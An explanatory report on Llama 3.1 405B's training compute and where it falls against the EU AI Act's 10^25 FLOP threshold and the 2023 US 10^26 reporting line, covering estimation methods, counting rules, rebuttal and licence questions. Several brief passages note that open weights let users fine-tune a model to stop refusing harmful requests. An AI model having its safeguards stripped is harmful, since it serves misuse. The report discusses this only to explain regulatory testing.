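# Llama 3.1 405B's training compute and the EU and US regulatory thresholds

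## The model, the unit of computation and the two legal lines

Llama 3.1 405B is a large language model, a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The American company Meta released it on 23 July 2024 and let anyone who accepted its licence download its 405 billion parameters, the values that training adjusts. Meta reports that the main training run took 3.8 × 10^25 arithmetic operations, which falls between two legal thresholds. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is among the most advanced, and places it in a tier for models with "systemic risk". An executive order that President Joe Biden signed in 2023 required companies to report to the US government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

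### The model and its weights

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) describes the model as a dense Transformer. The Transformer is the neural-network design behind most current language models, and "dense" means that every parameter takes part in processing every piece of text. To keep training stable, Meta chose this design over the main alternative, a mixture of experts, which sends each piece of text through only some of the parameters. Meta trained the model on 15.6 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), using almost fifty times as much computation as for the largest version of its predecessor, Llama 2. Meta released new versions of two smaller models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, on the same day as the 405B model.

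Llama 3.1 405B was a strong model for its time. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a database of AI models and their training, combines many benchmark results into one score. By that score, the model ranked second of the 67 that Epoch AI was tracking when it was released, according to the organisation's *Llama 3.1-405B* page. By 2026 it had fallen to 169th of 248.

Parameters are also called weights, and releasing them means publishing the files that contain them. A company that keeps its weights on its own servers can monitor how people use the model, refuse a customer or switch the model off. Meta gave up that control over Llama 3.1 405B by letting developers download the weights, train them further on new data and run them on their own machines, "all without sharing data with Meta" (*Introducing Llama 3.1*, 2024). Few people could do this at home, because 405 billion parameters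 take up about 810 gigabytes when stored at 16 bits each. Meta conceded that the average developer would find a model of this size hard to use. It also made an 8-bit version, which is half as large and fits on a single server node.

"Open-weight" means only that anyone can download the trained parameters, so it is a safer term for the release than "open source", which Meta uses. People dispute whether the licence, which Meta wrote itself, qualifies as open source.

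US and EU officials considered open weights when they wrote their rules. Biden's order, which the Federal Register published as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), has a separate section on models with widely available weights. It cites both substantial benefits to innovation and substantial security risks, such as the removal of a model's safeguards. The European Commission, the EU's executive, similarly says in its question-and-answer page *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* that open release can help safety research, among other things, but also makes risk mitigations easier to bypass or remove.

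### Operations, and operations per second

A floating-point number is a computer's version of scientific notation, with a fixed number of digits and an exponent. Adding or multiplying two of them is one floating-point operation, or FLOP. The AI Act's definition, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, repeats the wording of the American order: "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers". The only difference in what counts towards the two thresholds is that the American order also includes integer operations, those on whole numbers, presumably so that changing a model's number format would not exempt it.

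Training compute is the total number of these steps used to train a model. It is measured in FLOP, while the speed of chips and computing clusters is measured in FLOP per second, just as distance is measured in kilometres and speed in kilometres per hour. Press accounts often confuse the two, partly because the abbreviations look alike. "FLOPs" usually means a number of operations, and "FLOPS" usually means operations per second.

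Biden's order set a threshold of 10^26 total operations for models and a separate threshold for computing clusters of 10^20 operations per second in theoretical capacity. A cluster with exactly that capacity, running at its theoretical maximum, would take a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to perform 10^26 operations. It would pass 10^25 in a little over one day. Real clusters run below their theoretical maximum, so actual times would be longer.

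The number 10^25 is a 1 followed by 25 zeros, or ten trillion trillion. Each step up in the exponent multiplies the number by ten, so a developer who has just reached the European threshold of 10^25 has done a tenth of the computation needed to reach the American threshold of 10^26.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, estimated the cost of reaching each line in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (March 2024). An H100, then Nvidia's newest AI chip, can perform about 2 × 10^15 operations per second with 8-bit numbers, and he assumed a well-run training job might achieve 40 per cent of that. At that rate, 10^25 operations take 3.47 million chip-hours, or roughly 400 years on one chip, and cost $6.9 million at $2 an hour. Clark added half again for bugs and failed runs, which brought the total to about $10 million for the European line and $104 million for the American one.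 The Commission's figure for reaching 10^25 is higher, at tens of millions of euros. Clark's estimate is probably low, because it covers only chip time and assumes fast 8-bit arithmetic.

### Where the model falls

The European line is in Article 51 of the AI Act. It applies to general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. If the "cumulative amount of computation" used to train such a model exceeds 10^25 FLOP, the law presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The provider, the company that develops the model and places it on the EU market, then has extra duties unless it can rebut the presumption. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated briefing, records that the EU amended the Act in 2026. The threshold is still 10^25 in the text as it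 stood on 27 July 2026, which is on the European Commission's *Article 51* page.

The US threshold was originally temporary. The order covered "dual-use foundation models", which it defined mainly by their capabilities, such as making it substantially easier for non-experts to build biological weapons. Until the Secretary of Commerce determined which models should be subject to the reporting rules, the rules covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Llama 3.1 405B was trained on general text and code, so the relevant threshold was 10^26.

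The model's training compute, 3.8 × 10^25 operations, was 3.8 times the amount that triggers the European presumption. Reaching the American line would have taken about 2.6 times as much compute as Meta used. Meta's figure covers only pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. The Act's cumulative count also includes other steps, which can only push the model further above the European line.

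Epoch AI also keeps a list of models that it believes took at least 10^25 FLOP to train, and some of its estimates give a sense of the scale:

| Model or legal line | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of the EU line |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 6.3 × 10^24 | 0.63 |
| EU line | 10^25 | 1 |
| Nemotron-4 340B (Nvidia) | 1.8 × 10^25 | 1.8 |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 2.1 × 10^25 | 2.1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 3.8 |
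| US line of 2023 | 10^26 | 10 |
| Grok-3 (xAI) | 4.6 × 10^26 | 46 |

The GPT-4 figure is rough because OpenAI has not published the details of its training. The figures for the open-weight models are much more certain because their developers disclosed the number of parameters and the amount of training data.

Nvidia released the weights of Nemotron-4 340B, which is also above 10^25 (see the Nemotron row), before Meta released Llama 3.1 405B. The common claim that Llama 3.1 405B was the first open-weight model above that figure is therefore wrong. The mistake may come from Meta's announcement, which called it "the first frontier-level open source AI model". That claim is about performance and is more defensible, since Llama beat Nemotron on nearly every benchmark for which Meta's paper gives both scores. Llama also took about twice the compute, and Epoch AI's list has no earlier open-weight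 model with a higher compute figure.

### Why lawmakers counted operations

The EU and the US both wanted to single out models with dangerous or unusually strong capabilities, and used training compute as a stand-in. Much of its appeal is that developers can estimate it early. They have to plan and reserve computing power months ahead, whereas they can test capabilities only once they have a model. According to the Commission's question-and-answer page, providers can know before training ends whether a model will cross the line, and the Act gives them two weeks from when they know to notify the Commission. Early notice matters more for open-weight models, because a developer can do little about the copies once people have downloaded them. The Commission accordingly expects that providers may need to assess and reduce systemic risks before an open release.

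Compute also tracks cost, so a threshold that costs millions to reach excludes university groups and small firms without a separate exemption. In early 2025 the Commission said that "a handful" of developers had models in the systemic-risk tier. Clark had predicted a year earlier that the 10^25 threshold would cover more companies than legislators expected, and so far he appears to be right. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had found 33 publicly disclosed models at or above the threshold, from a dozen developers, and could not rule out another 22.

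Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, but the relation is loose. Meta reports that its largest model outperforms the smaller ones trained by the same procedure, as scaling laws (measured relations between compute and performance) would predict. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the 8-billion, 70-billion and 405-billion models scored 69.4, 83.6 and 87.3. Epoch AI finds the relation steady enough to estimate a model's training compute from its benchmark scores when the developer keeps the figure secret. On models whose compute was already known, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Llama 3.1 405B, the method gave 2.6 × 10^25, while the true figure was 3.8 × 10^25.

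That average error is nearly as large as the gap between Llama 3.1 405B and the US threshold. Across companies, a model trained with more compute is not always more capable. Nemotron-4 340B took nearly three times the compute of Llama 3 70B, yet in Meta's tests the updated 70B model scored slightly higher on MMLU and much higher on MATH, a set of competition problems (68.0 against 41.1). This may be partly because Meta used the 405B model to improve its smaller ones, which a count of the smaller model's own training compute leaves out. EU law would still presume that the lower-scoring Nemotron model has high-impact capabilities, but would not presume this of the 70B model.

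### The dates

The two regimes overlapped for less than six months, and the model came out just before the overlap began.

- 30 October 2023: President Biden signs Executive Order 14110, which contains the 10^26 reporting line.
- 23 July 2024: Meta releases Llama 3.1 405B.
- 1 August 2024: the AI Act enters into force, though, as the European Commission explains, its parts start to apply in stages.
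- 20 January 2025: President Donald Trump revokes Biden's order on his first day back in office, through an order that the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* identifies as Executive Order 14148.
- 2 August 2025: the AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models begin to apply. For the first year the Commission has no power to enforce them, as it sets out in *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.
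- 2 August 2026: the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these providers, starts enforcement, which the Commission announced in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). It can now demand information, order a model's withdrawal from the market and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

Providers of models that were on the EU market before August 2025 have longer to comply, until 2 August 2027, under Article 111 of the Act (reproduced on Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* page).

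Neither threshold required Meta to do anything about Llama 3.1 405B before releasing it. The US executive order was in force on the day Meta published the weights, but the model's training compute was below the order's threshold for models. The EU threshold became law nine days later and would not impose any duties for more than a year.

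## How the figure of 3.8 × 10^25 is calculated and what it leaves out

Developers usually estimate training compute instead of measuring it. They can calculate it from the model's size and the amount of text it processed, or from the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran. An annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) sets out both methods, and providers may use either. Meta has published enough information about Llama 3.1 405B for anyone to try both.

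### From parameters and tokens

For a dense Transformer, the usual formula is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

With Meta's numbers, 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion comes to 3.79 × 10^25. That rounds to the published figure, so Meta probably used this formula or one very close to it.

The factor of 6 comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan and colleagues, 2020). Training on a token begins with a forward pass, in which the model makes its prediction. The model multiplies each parameter by an input and adds the product to a running total, which takes two operations per parameter. In the backward pass that follows, the training software works out how to adjust every parameter to improve the prediction. This takes about four operations per parameter because the software has to calculate one set of gradients for the parameters and another for the inputs,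 as *CWM* (2025), a Meta paper on a later coding model, explains. The total is about six operations per parameter, so training Llama 3.1 405B took about 2.43 trillion operations per token.

The formula leaves out most of the computation for attention, the step in which the model relates each token to the ones before it. The amount depends on the length of the text as well as the size of the model. *CWM* gives it as 6 × sequence length × width × layers for each token, where width is the number of values that represent a token. Llama 3.1 405B has a width of 16,384 and 126 layers, and for most of its training it read sequences of 8,192 tokens. Attention therefore added about 100 billion operations per token, or 4 per cent, which would bring the total to 3.95 × 10^25.

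In a guide to benchmarking its chips on this model, Nvidia counts 2.17 × 10^16 operations for each sequence of 8,192 tokens, or 4.1 × 10^25 over 15.6 trillion tokens. This is higher than 3.8 × 10^25 mainly because Nvidia includes the operations for relating each token to later ones, which are unnecessary in a model that predicts the next token.

Attention accounts for a larger share of the operations in small models. *ForgeTrain* (2026), a paper on software for training models, gives a share of 18.8 per cent for a model with half a billion parameters. Kaplan and colleagues suggest ignoring attention when the model's width is much larger than a twelfth of the sequence length. Llama easily meets this condition, since its width is 16,384 and a twelfth of its sequence length is 683. The Commission repeats the test in a footnote but applies it to the number of parameters instead of the width.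 This looks like a mistake, since practically every language model would pass that version.

The approximation is less accurate for the end of pre-training, when Meta gradually lengthened the sequences to about 131,000 tokens. At that length, attention takes about two-thirds as much compute as everything else combined. Meta used roughly 800 billion tokens for this stage. Its paper describes the 15.6 trillion tokens as training with the shorter sequences, so the 800 billion may be additional. If so, they would add at most about 3.2 × 10^24 operations, or just under 9 per cent.

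### From chips and hours

The hardware method uses a different formula:

training compute = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that goes into useful training arithmetic. Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B* page, which carries the model card for the whole family, gives 30.84 million H100 chip-hours (the number of chips multiplied by the hours they ran) for the 405B model. Nvidia gives the H100's peak speed as 989 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, and Meta measured utilisation against this 16-bit peak.

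At full utilisation, 30.84 million GPU hours × 3,600 seconds per hour × 989 trillion operations per second comes to 1.1 × 10^26 operations. Meta's published figure of 3.8 × 10^25 is about 35 per cent of that.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports utilisation higher than 35 per cent, at 43 per cent on 8,192 chips, 41 per cent on 16,384 chips and 38 per cent with the longest sequences. Most of the gap comes from downtime. Meta measured those percentages while training was running, but chip-hours keep accumulating when it stops. In one 54-day period Meta had 466 interruptions, and it puts useful training time at a little over 90 per cent of the total. Counting the downtime lowers the 41 per cent figure to about 37 per cent, which is close to 35.

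Meta reports a speed of 400 trillion operations per second per chip when using 16,384 chips. At that speed, and with 90 per cent useful time, 3.79 × 10^25 operations would take about 29.3 million chip-hours, about 1.6 million fewer than Meta's total. This difference is small enough that several things could explain it. The long-sequence stage would account for most or all of it if its tokens are not included in the 15.6 trillion. Meta's total may also include some fine-tuning.

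Utilisation is the weak point of the hardware method, because outsiders often have to guess it. The Commission assumes 50 per cent in its worked examples, and Nvidia achieved 54 to 55 per cent when it ran the full model on up to 2,304 chips. Assuming 50 per cent for Meta's run gives 5.5 × 10^25, which is 45 per cent too high. The formula using parameters and tokens is better for a dense model whose size and training data are public. The hardware method is most useful when a developer keeps those numbers secret, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.

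### Capacity and use

Meta's chips could have performed 1.1 × 10^26 operations in the hours it used them. If the US threshold had counted this capacity, Llama 3.1 405B would have exceeded it by about 10 per cent. The total would also have depended on the number format, because an H100 is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers. At that speed, the same chip-hours amount to 2.2 × 10^26 operations.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), which proposes a role for cloud companies in AI regulation, also distinguishes the compute that a customer's job consumes from the theoretical budget, the most that a set of chips could perform in a given time. A cloud company can easily tell how many chips a customer rented and for how long, but it would need to know more about the job to tell how much of that capacity went into training. A company that went by the theoretical budget alone would have wrongly placed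 a run like Meta's above the US threshold.

Biden's order used both measures. Its threshold for computing clusters refers to "theoretical maximum computing capacity", while its threshold for models, in the Federal Register text, covers any model trained using a "quantity of computing power greater than" 10^26 operations. "Computing power" alone could mean capacity, but since the order specifies theoretical capacity for clusters, the natural reading of the model threshold is operations actually performed.

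### What the Commission counts

The AI Act refers to the "cumulative" compute used for training, and one of its recitals gives pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as examples. The general rule in the Commission's guidelines is that providers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. The guidelines are not binding on providers, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

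That includes synthetic data, which is text that a model generates for use in training. If the data are not public, the provider has to count the compute used to generate them, even for samples it later discards. In the Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, and all 100 count. This applies to Meta, which typically generated between 10 and 30 answers to a prompt and kept the best. Providers that combine the parameters of several models must also count the compute used to train each of them. Meta combined models in this way at each stage of fine-tuning, by averaging models from different experiments.

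The Commission lets providers leave out several other kinds of work:

- Evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), because they only diagnose the model.
- Experiments that help only through what people learn from them. Meta trained a series of small models, using up to 10^22 operations for each, to decide how large the main one should be.
- Reward models, which score a model's answers during training. Meta trained these from its own pre-trained model, but the exclusion applies even then.
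- Parent models in distillation, where a smaller model learns from a larger one's outputs. This makes no difference to the 405B model's own total but a large one to its descendants.
- Synthetic data that anyone can access, since a developer may be unable to tell them from other public text.
- Recomputation. Developers short of memory sometimes discard intermediate results and calculate them again during the backward pass. Repeating the whole forward pass would raise the cost from six operations per parameter to eight. Meta avoided this for sequences of 8,192 tokens.

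The Commission also counts every operation equally, whatever the precision of the numbers. A developer who switches from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic can train faster and more cheaply, but the compute total stays the same.

Providers must document their assumptions and give estimates that are, in their own best judgement, accurate to within 30 per cent. For a reported figure of 3.8 × 10^25, that allows a range of about 2.7 to 4.9 × 10^25, which is above the European threshold and below the American one. The estimate of 5.5 × 10^25, which assumes 50 per cent utilisation, would fall just outside the margin, because Meta's figure is 31 per cent below it.

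### How much post-training could add

The 30 per cent margin covers errors in the estimate, but Meta's figure leaves out whole steps that the Commission would count. Post-training, which turned the pre-trained model into a useful assistant, took six rounds. In each, Meta fine-tuned the model on example conversations and then trained it on pairs of better and worse answers. According to Meta's announcement, the vast majority of the fine-tuning examples were synthetic, and the model card lists the number as over 25 million.

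Meta also trained a branch of the main model, the "code expert", on a further trillion tokens, mostly code. Meta used it to collect better human annotations and generate synthetic examples. The Commission might treat the code expert as a parent model and exclude its training compute, though the guidelines do not address this case specifically.

Meta did not publish a compute figure for any of this. Its disclosures do allow a rough estimate, and the one below is deliberately generous:

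| Step | Basis for the estimate | Operations (× 10^25) |
|---|---|---|
| Main pre-training | 405 billion parameters, 15.6 trillion tokens | 3.79 |
| Attention in main pre-training | Sequences of 8,192 tokens | 0.16 |
| Long-sequence stage | 800 billion extra tokens, all at maximum length | 0.32 |
| Code expert | 1 trillion tokens, same size as the main model | 0.24 |
| Fine-tuning on examples | 6 rounds of 9,000 steps, 16 million tokens per step | 0.21 |
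| Synthetic examples | 25 million examples, each generated 30 times | 0.05 |
| Total | | 4.77 |

The fine-tuning row is the least certain. Meta reports between 8,500 and 9,000 steps but not the number of tokens per step, so the table uses the largest batch size from pre-training. The synthetic row uses Meta's average of 846 tokens per example and assumes that the 405B model generated every example, including the prompts. The table omits the training on pairs of answers, a second expert model for languages other than English, and the samples that Meta discarded when it searched for correct solutions to hard mathematics problems, because Meta gave too little information to estimate them.

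Even so, the missing steps would have to total more than 5 × 10^25 operations, well above all of pre-training, to take the model past the US threshold of 10^26. Generating synthetic data could hardly account for that much alone, because each token takes only a forward pass, or about 810 billion operations for a model of this size. Starting from 3.8 × 10^25, Meta would have had to generate about 77 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. That is nearly five times as many as it used for pre-training, and far more than the 0.6 trillion or so generously assumed in the table.

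This was typical when the EU was drafting the AI Act. Pre-training then accounted for 90 to 99 per cent of training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*. One exception was Swift, a small robotics model whose fine-tuning took about twice as much compute as its pre-training, according to Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). At the same ratio, Llama 3.1 405B's total training compute would have been 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP.

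### Rules for counting

Biden's order set a threshold and named the type of operation, but unlike the Commission's annex, it did not specify what to include, such as compute used for fine-tuning, synthetic data or samples that the developer discarded. This made no difference for Llama 3.1 405B, whose total stays below 10^26 with or without those steps. But a developer with a model at 9 × 10^25 could not have determined from the order whether those steps put it over the threshold.

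Heim and Koessler noted in 2024 that no standard method existed for measuring training compute, and recommended following guidance from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies. They did not think the details were critical, because the compute used for the largest pre-training runs was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, an error of 30 per cent equals a little over two months of growth. They also considered fine-tuning impractical to measure, since developers fine-tune the same model many times, often after its release.

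In its *Issue Brief*, the Frontier Model Forum says it would prefer thresholds based on capabilities, and suggests that compute could meanwhile be one of several triggers for testing a model directly. Its members have an obvious interest in how regulators count compute, since the rules would apply mainly to their own models. This is a good reason for a public body to write the definitions, as the Commission has done.

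Heim and Koessler's argument works well for Llama 3.1 405B, where any sensible method gives between about 3.8 and 5 × 10^25. It works less well for newer models. Epoch AI points out that developers now rely heavily on distillation, synthetic data and training for step-by-step reasoning, all of which can use a lot of compute and often go uncounted. When these steps make up much of the total, counting discarded samples, for example, could put a model over a threshold.

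### Checking the figure from outside

Epoch AI estimates compute from benchmark scores by fitting an S-shaped curve for each benchmark, relating models' scores to their known training compute. It then uses each curve to find the compute that corresponds to a given score and takes the median across benchmarks. To test the method, it hid a model's true compute and estimated it from the other models.

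The estimate of 2.6 × 10^25 for the 405B model came from hiding that model alone. When Epoch AI hid all three Llama 3 models, so that the curves could not use data from the two smaller ones, the estimate rose to 4.6 × 10^25. Both estimates correctly place the model above the EU threshold and below the US one. The second test was much less accurate for the 70-billion-parameter model. It gave an estimate of 2.0 × 10^25 when the actual figure was 6.3 × 10^24, which would have wrongly placed the model above the EU threshold. The 90 per cent range around the method's average error runs from a factor of 1.1 to a factor of 5. A regulator could use this method to decide which developers to question, but not to settle a case near a threshold.

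Epoch AI rates its own figure of 3.8 × 10^25 for the 405B model as "high-precision", but it calculated that figure from the number of parameters and training tokens, so the figure does not independently confirm Meta's. The chip-hours are a partly separate check, though they also come from Meta. Anyone can download the public weights and count the parameters, but outsiders have to rely on Meta's count of the training tokens.

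## The EU presumption of systemic risk and the duties it adds

Any reasonable estimate of its training compute puts Llama 3.1 405B above the EU threshold, so the AI Act presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities. Unless Meta rebuts this presumption, the model falls into the Act's systemic-risk tier and Meta has additional duties. The rules are in Articles 51 to 55.

### How a model enters the tier

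A general-purpose model is classified as having systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models, or if the European Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact. Under Article 51, the Commission can add benchmarks and other indicators of high-impact capabilities, and it must amend the compute threshold when necessary to keep up with the state of the art. It had added no benchmarks when it published its guidelines in July 2025, so training compute was the only concrete test.

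A model that matched the most advanced ones after less than 10^25 training operations would legally belong to the systemic-risk tier at once, but its provider would not have to tell anyone. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a provider has to give notice only when its model crosses that threshold or when it makes a large enough modification to a model already in the tier.

The Act defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to high-impact capabilities and has a significant impact on the EU market, either through the model's reach or through harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread at scale through the products and services built on the model. A provider who shows that a model lacks high-impact capabilities has therefore also shown that it poses no systemic risk as the Act defines it.

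### Notification and designation

Providers must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will, whichever comes first, according to the European Commission's *Article 52* page. Under the guidelines, providers are expected to estimate their compute before the main pre-training run starts. Llama 3.1 405B passed 10^25 operations after about 4.1 trillion tokens, roughly a quarter of the way through its main run, but under the current rules the two weeks would have started once Meta knew from its plans that the model would cross the threshold. The notification must give the estimate to two significant figures and explain the method. A provider whose estimate falls below the threshold must keep monitoring its compute in case the total grows.

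If a provider fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can designate the model on its own initiative and fine the provider. The duties still apply from the moment the model met the condition.

The Commission can also designate a model that is below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of 60 independent experts. It says a less advanced model might still pose systemic risks because of its reach, scalability or scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks). A provider can ask for a reassessment six months after designation if it has new reasons. The Commission must also publish a list of the models in the tier and keep it up to date.

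### Could Meta rebut the presumption?

Article 52 lets a provider argue, when it notifies the European Commission, that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risks because of its specific characteristics. The provider bears the burden of proof. According to the Commission's guidelines, it should submit benchmark results, or forecasts if training is not finished, and preferably details such as the model's architecture, training data and expected use of tools. The Commission then decides whether the arguments "manifestly" call the presumption into question, considering, among other things, how far the model exceeds the threshold.

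The Commission must send the provider a draft decision and hear its response before rejecting the arguments. The duties continue to apply in the meantime. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end on the day it informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, and the Commission could still designate the same model later.

If this procedure had been available in July 2024, Meta would have had a weak case, because it would have had to contradict its own announcement that the model's capabilities "rival the best closed source models". Outsiders broadly agreed with that assessment. The software developer Simon Willison wrote on the day of release that the model was competitive with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then the leading models of OpenAI and Anthropic. The model also ranked second on Epoch AI's list.

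The case is much stronger in 2026, because the guidelines do not tie "most advanced" to a fixed level of capability, and the Commission compares a model with others at the time of notification. Llama 3.1 405B is in 169th place on Epoch AI's list, so it would be hard to argue that it is among the most advanced. Grok-3 took about twelve times as much compute to train. *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta considers its newer Muse Wonder model a match for ChatGPT and Claude.

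A rebuttal based on current benchmark results would probably succeed. However, Llama 3.1 405B's training compute is 3.8 times the threshold, which counts against Meta, and the guidelines do not specify how close to the frontier a model must be to count as one of the most advanced. Even if the Commission accepted the rebuttal, it could then designate the model as posing systemic risk because of its reach.

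The timing rules favour a company that notifies late. Article 52 lets a provider argue against the classification when it notifies, but its reassessment procedure covers only models that the Commission has designated. A provider that notified at launch and accepted the classification has no express procedure for challenging it once its model has fallen far behind newer ones. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B before the notification duty existed, so it could submit its first notification, with arguments, when the model is already old. The Commission could remove this difference by raising the threshold, which would lift the presumption for every model below the new threshold.

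A provider could instead concede that its model has high-impact capabilities but argue that existing or planned mitigations make it safe. The Commission does not accept this argument. It reasons that the model still poses risks, which the provider must keep assessing and reducing, and that the mitigations can count towards that duty. This makes particular sense for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can fine-tune it to stop refusing harmful requests. A classification that depended on those refusals would be out of date within days of release.

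### The duties of ordinary providers

According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, every provider of a general-purpose model must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to identify and respect rights holders' opt-outs. The provider must also publish a summary of the training content that follows the AI Office's template. Both duties still apply when a model is released openly because, according to the Commission, published weights do not necessarily reveal what the developer trained on or whether it respected copyright.

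Providers also have three duties that the Act waives for some open models:

- They must keep technical documentation on how they trained and tested the model, and give it to the AI Office or national authorities on request.
- They must give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits and to meet their own legal duties.
- Providers from outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative inside it, under Article 54.

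The waiver applies if the provider publishes the weights, along with information on the architecture and on how to use the model, under a free and open-source licence. The rationale is that publication already provides most of the transparency these duties are meant to secure. The waiver does not cover models in the systemic-risk tier, so Llama 3.1 405B cannot benefit from it while the presumption stands.

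Appointing a representative would be a small burden for Meta. Under its licence, users in the European Economic Area contract with an Irish subsidiary, Meta Platforms Ireland Limited, and most others contract with the American parent company. The parent is probably the provider, since the Act bases that status on who developed the model or had it developed, but it could presumably appoint the subsidiary as its representative.

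### The licence

Llama 3.1 405B would not qualify for the waiver even if it were outside the systemic-risk tier, because of a clause in Meta's *Llama 3.1 Community License Agreement* (2024). The clause applies to any company whose products, together with those of its affiliates, had more than 700 million monthly active users in the calendar month before Llama 3.1's release. Such a company must request a license, which Meta may grant "in its sole discretion", and cannot exercise any rights under the agreement until Meta does so.

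Fortune (2023) reported the same limit in the earlier licence for Llama 2, and Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License* also contains it.

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a licence counts as free and open source only if it lets people access, use, modify and redistribute the model. If any of these rights is missing, the provider loses the waiver. The guidelines' examples of disqualifying restrictions include a requirement for additional licensing when monthly active users exceed a certain number, which closely resembles Meta's clause.

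Meta could reply that the clause affects very few companies. The user count is fixed at June 2024, the month before release, so a start-up that passes 700 million users later keeps all its rights. The clause also does not mention payment, so it is less clearly a breach of the separate condition that the provider must not charge for the model. But the guidelines make no exception for restrictions that affect only a few companies. Meta would have a better chance at the Court of Justice of the European Union, the only body that can give a binding interpretation of the Act.

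Other parts of the licence are more debatable. The guidelines allow proportionate, safety-oriented limits on use, which would cover Meta's bans on terrorism and child exploitation, but less clearly its bans on spam or on all military uses. Meta also requires anyone who distributes a model trained on Llama's outputs to start that model's name with "Llama", which goes further than an ordinary credit.

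A successful rebuttal would therefore free Meta from the systemic-risk duties, but Meta would also have to change the licence to regain the waiver.

### What crossing the line added

Llama 3.1 70B is a good comparison because Meta released it under the same licence but trained it with about 6.3 × 10^24 operations, 37 per cent below the systemic-risk threshold. It is still clearly a general-purpose model. The Commission's rough test is whether a model can generate language and took more than 10^23 operations to train, and the 70B model took about 63 times that many.

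The Commission's cumulative count is unlikely to take the 70B model over the threshold. It would include the compute Meta used to generate any private synthetic data with the 405B model to train the 70B model, but not the compute used to train the 405B model itself. For the synthetic data alone to take the 70B model over the threshold, Meta would have had to generate about 4.6 trillion tokens, far more than the roughly 0.6 trillion generously assumed for the 405B model's post-training.

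The table compares the two models' duties once the rules apply to them, assuming the Commission neither accepts a rebuttal for the larger model nor designates the smaller one.

| Duty | 70B, Meta's licence | 70B, if the licence were open source | 405B, either licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright policy and training summary | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Technical documentation, information for developers, EU representative | Yes | No | Yes |
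| Notification to the Commission | No | No | Yes |
| Model evaluation and adversarial testing | No | No | Yes |
| Assessing and mitigating systemic risks | No | No | Yes |
| Incident reporting | No | No | Yes |
| Cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

Under Meta's licence, crossing the threshold added only the duties in the last five rows, because the documentation duties apply to both models. A company that used a standard open-source licence would also lose the waiver from those documentation duties, which accounts of the Act often present as a main consequence of entering the tier.

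### Article 55 and the Code of Practice

The systemic-risk duties are short in the law itself. Under Article 55, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk* page reproduces, a provider must:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level;
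- track, document and report serious incidents;
- ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

The safety and security chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) describes these duties in detail. Signing the Code is voluntary, and Meta has refused. But the Commission expects companies that have not signed to explain how they comply by other means, for instance by comparing their measures with the Code's, so the chapter is still the best guide to what Article 55 requires in practice.

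Signatories must always examine four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour. They set criteria in advance for how much risk is acceptable, test the model against them, and release it only if it passes. By the day of release, they must normally give the AI Office a report that justifies the decision to release the model.

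The chapter has no general exemption for open-weight models. It treats them differently in some places. In others it applies the same commitments, but these have much less effect once people have downloaded the weights.

### Testing and mitigation

The duty to evaluate a model works well for open weights because the provider can do it before release, but the evaluation should be stricter than for a model that runs only on a company's own servers. Samwald and colleagues require safety measures that withstand attacks such as fine-tuning, taking into account how the provider plans to distribute the model. Testers must match the skills of the people who might realistically misuse it. For Llama 3.1 405B, this would mean testing versions deliberately modified to stop refusing requests, since some users would certainly make them.

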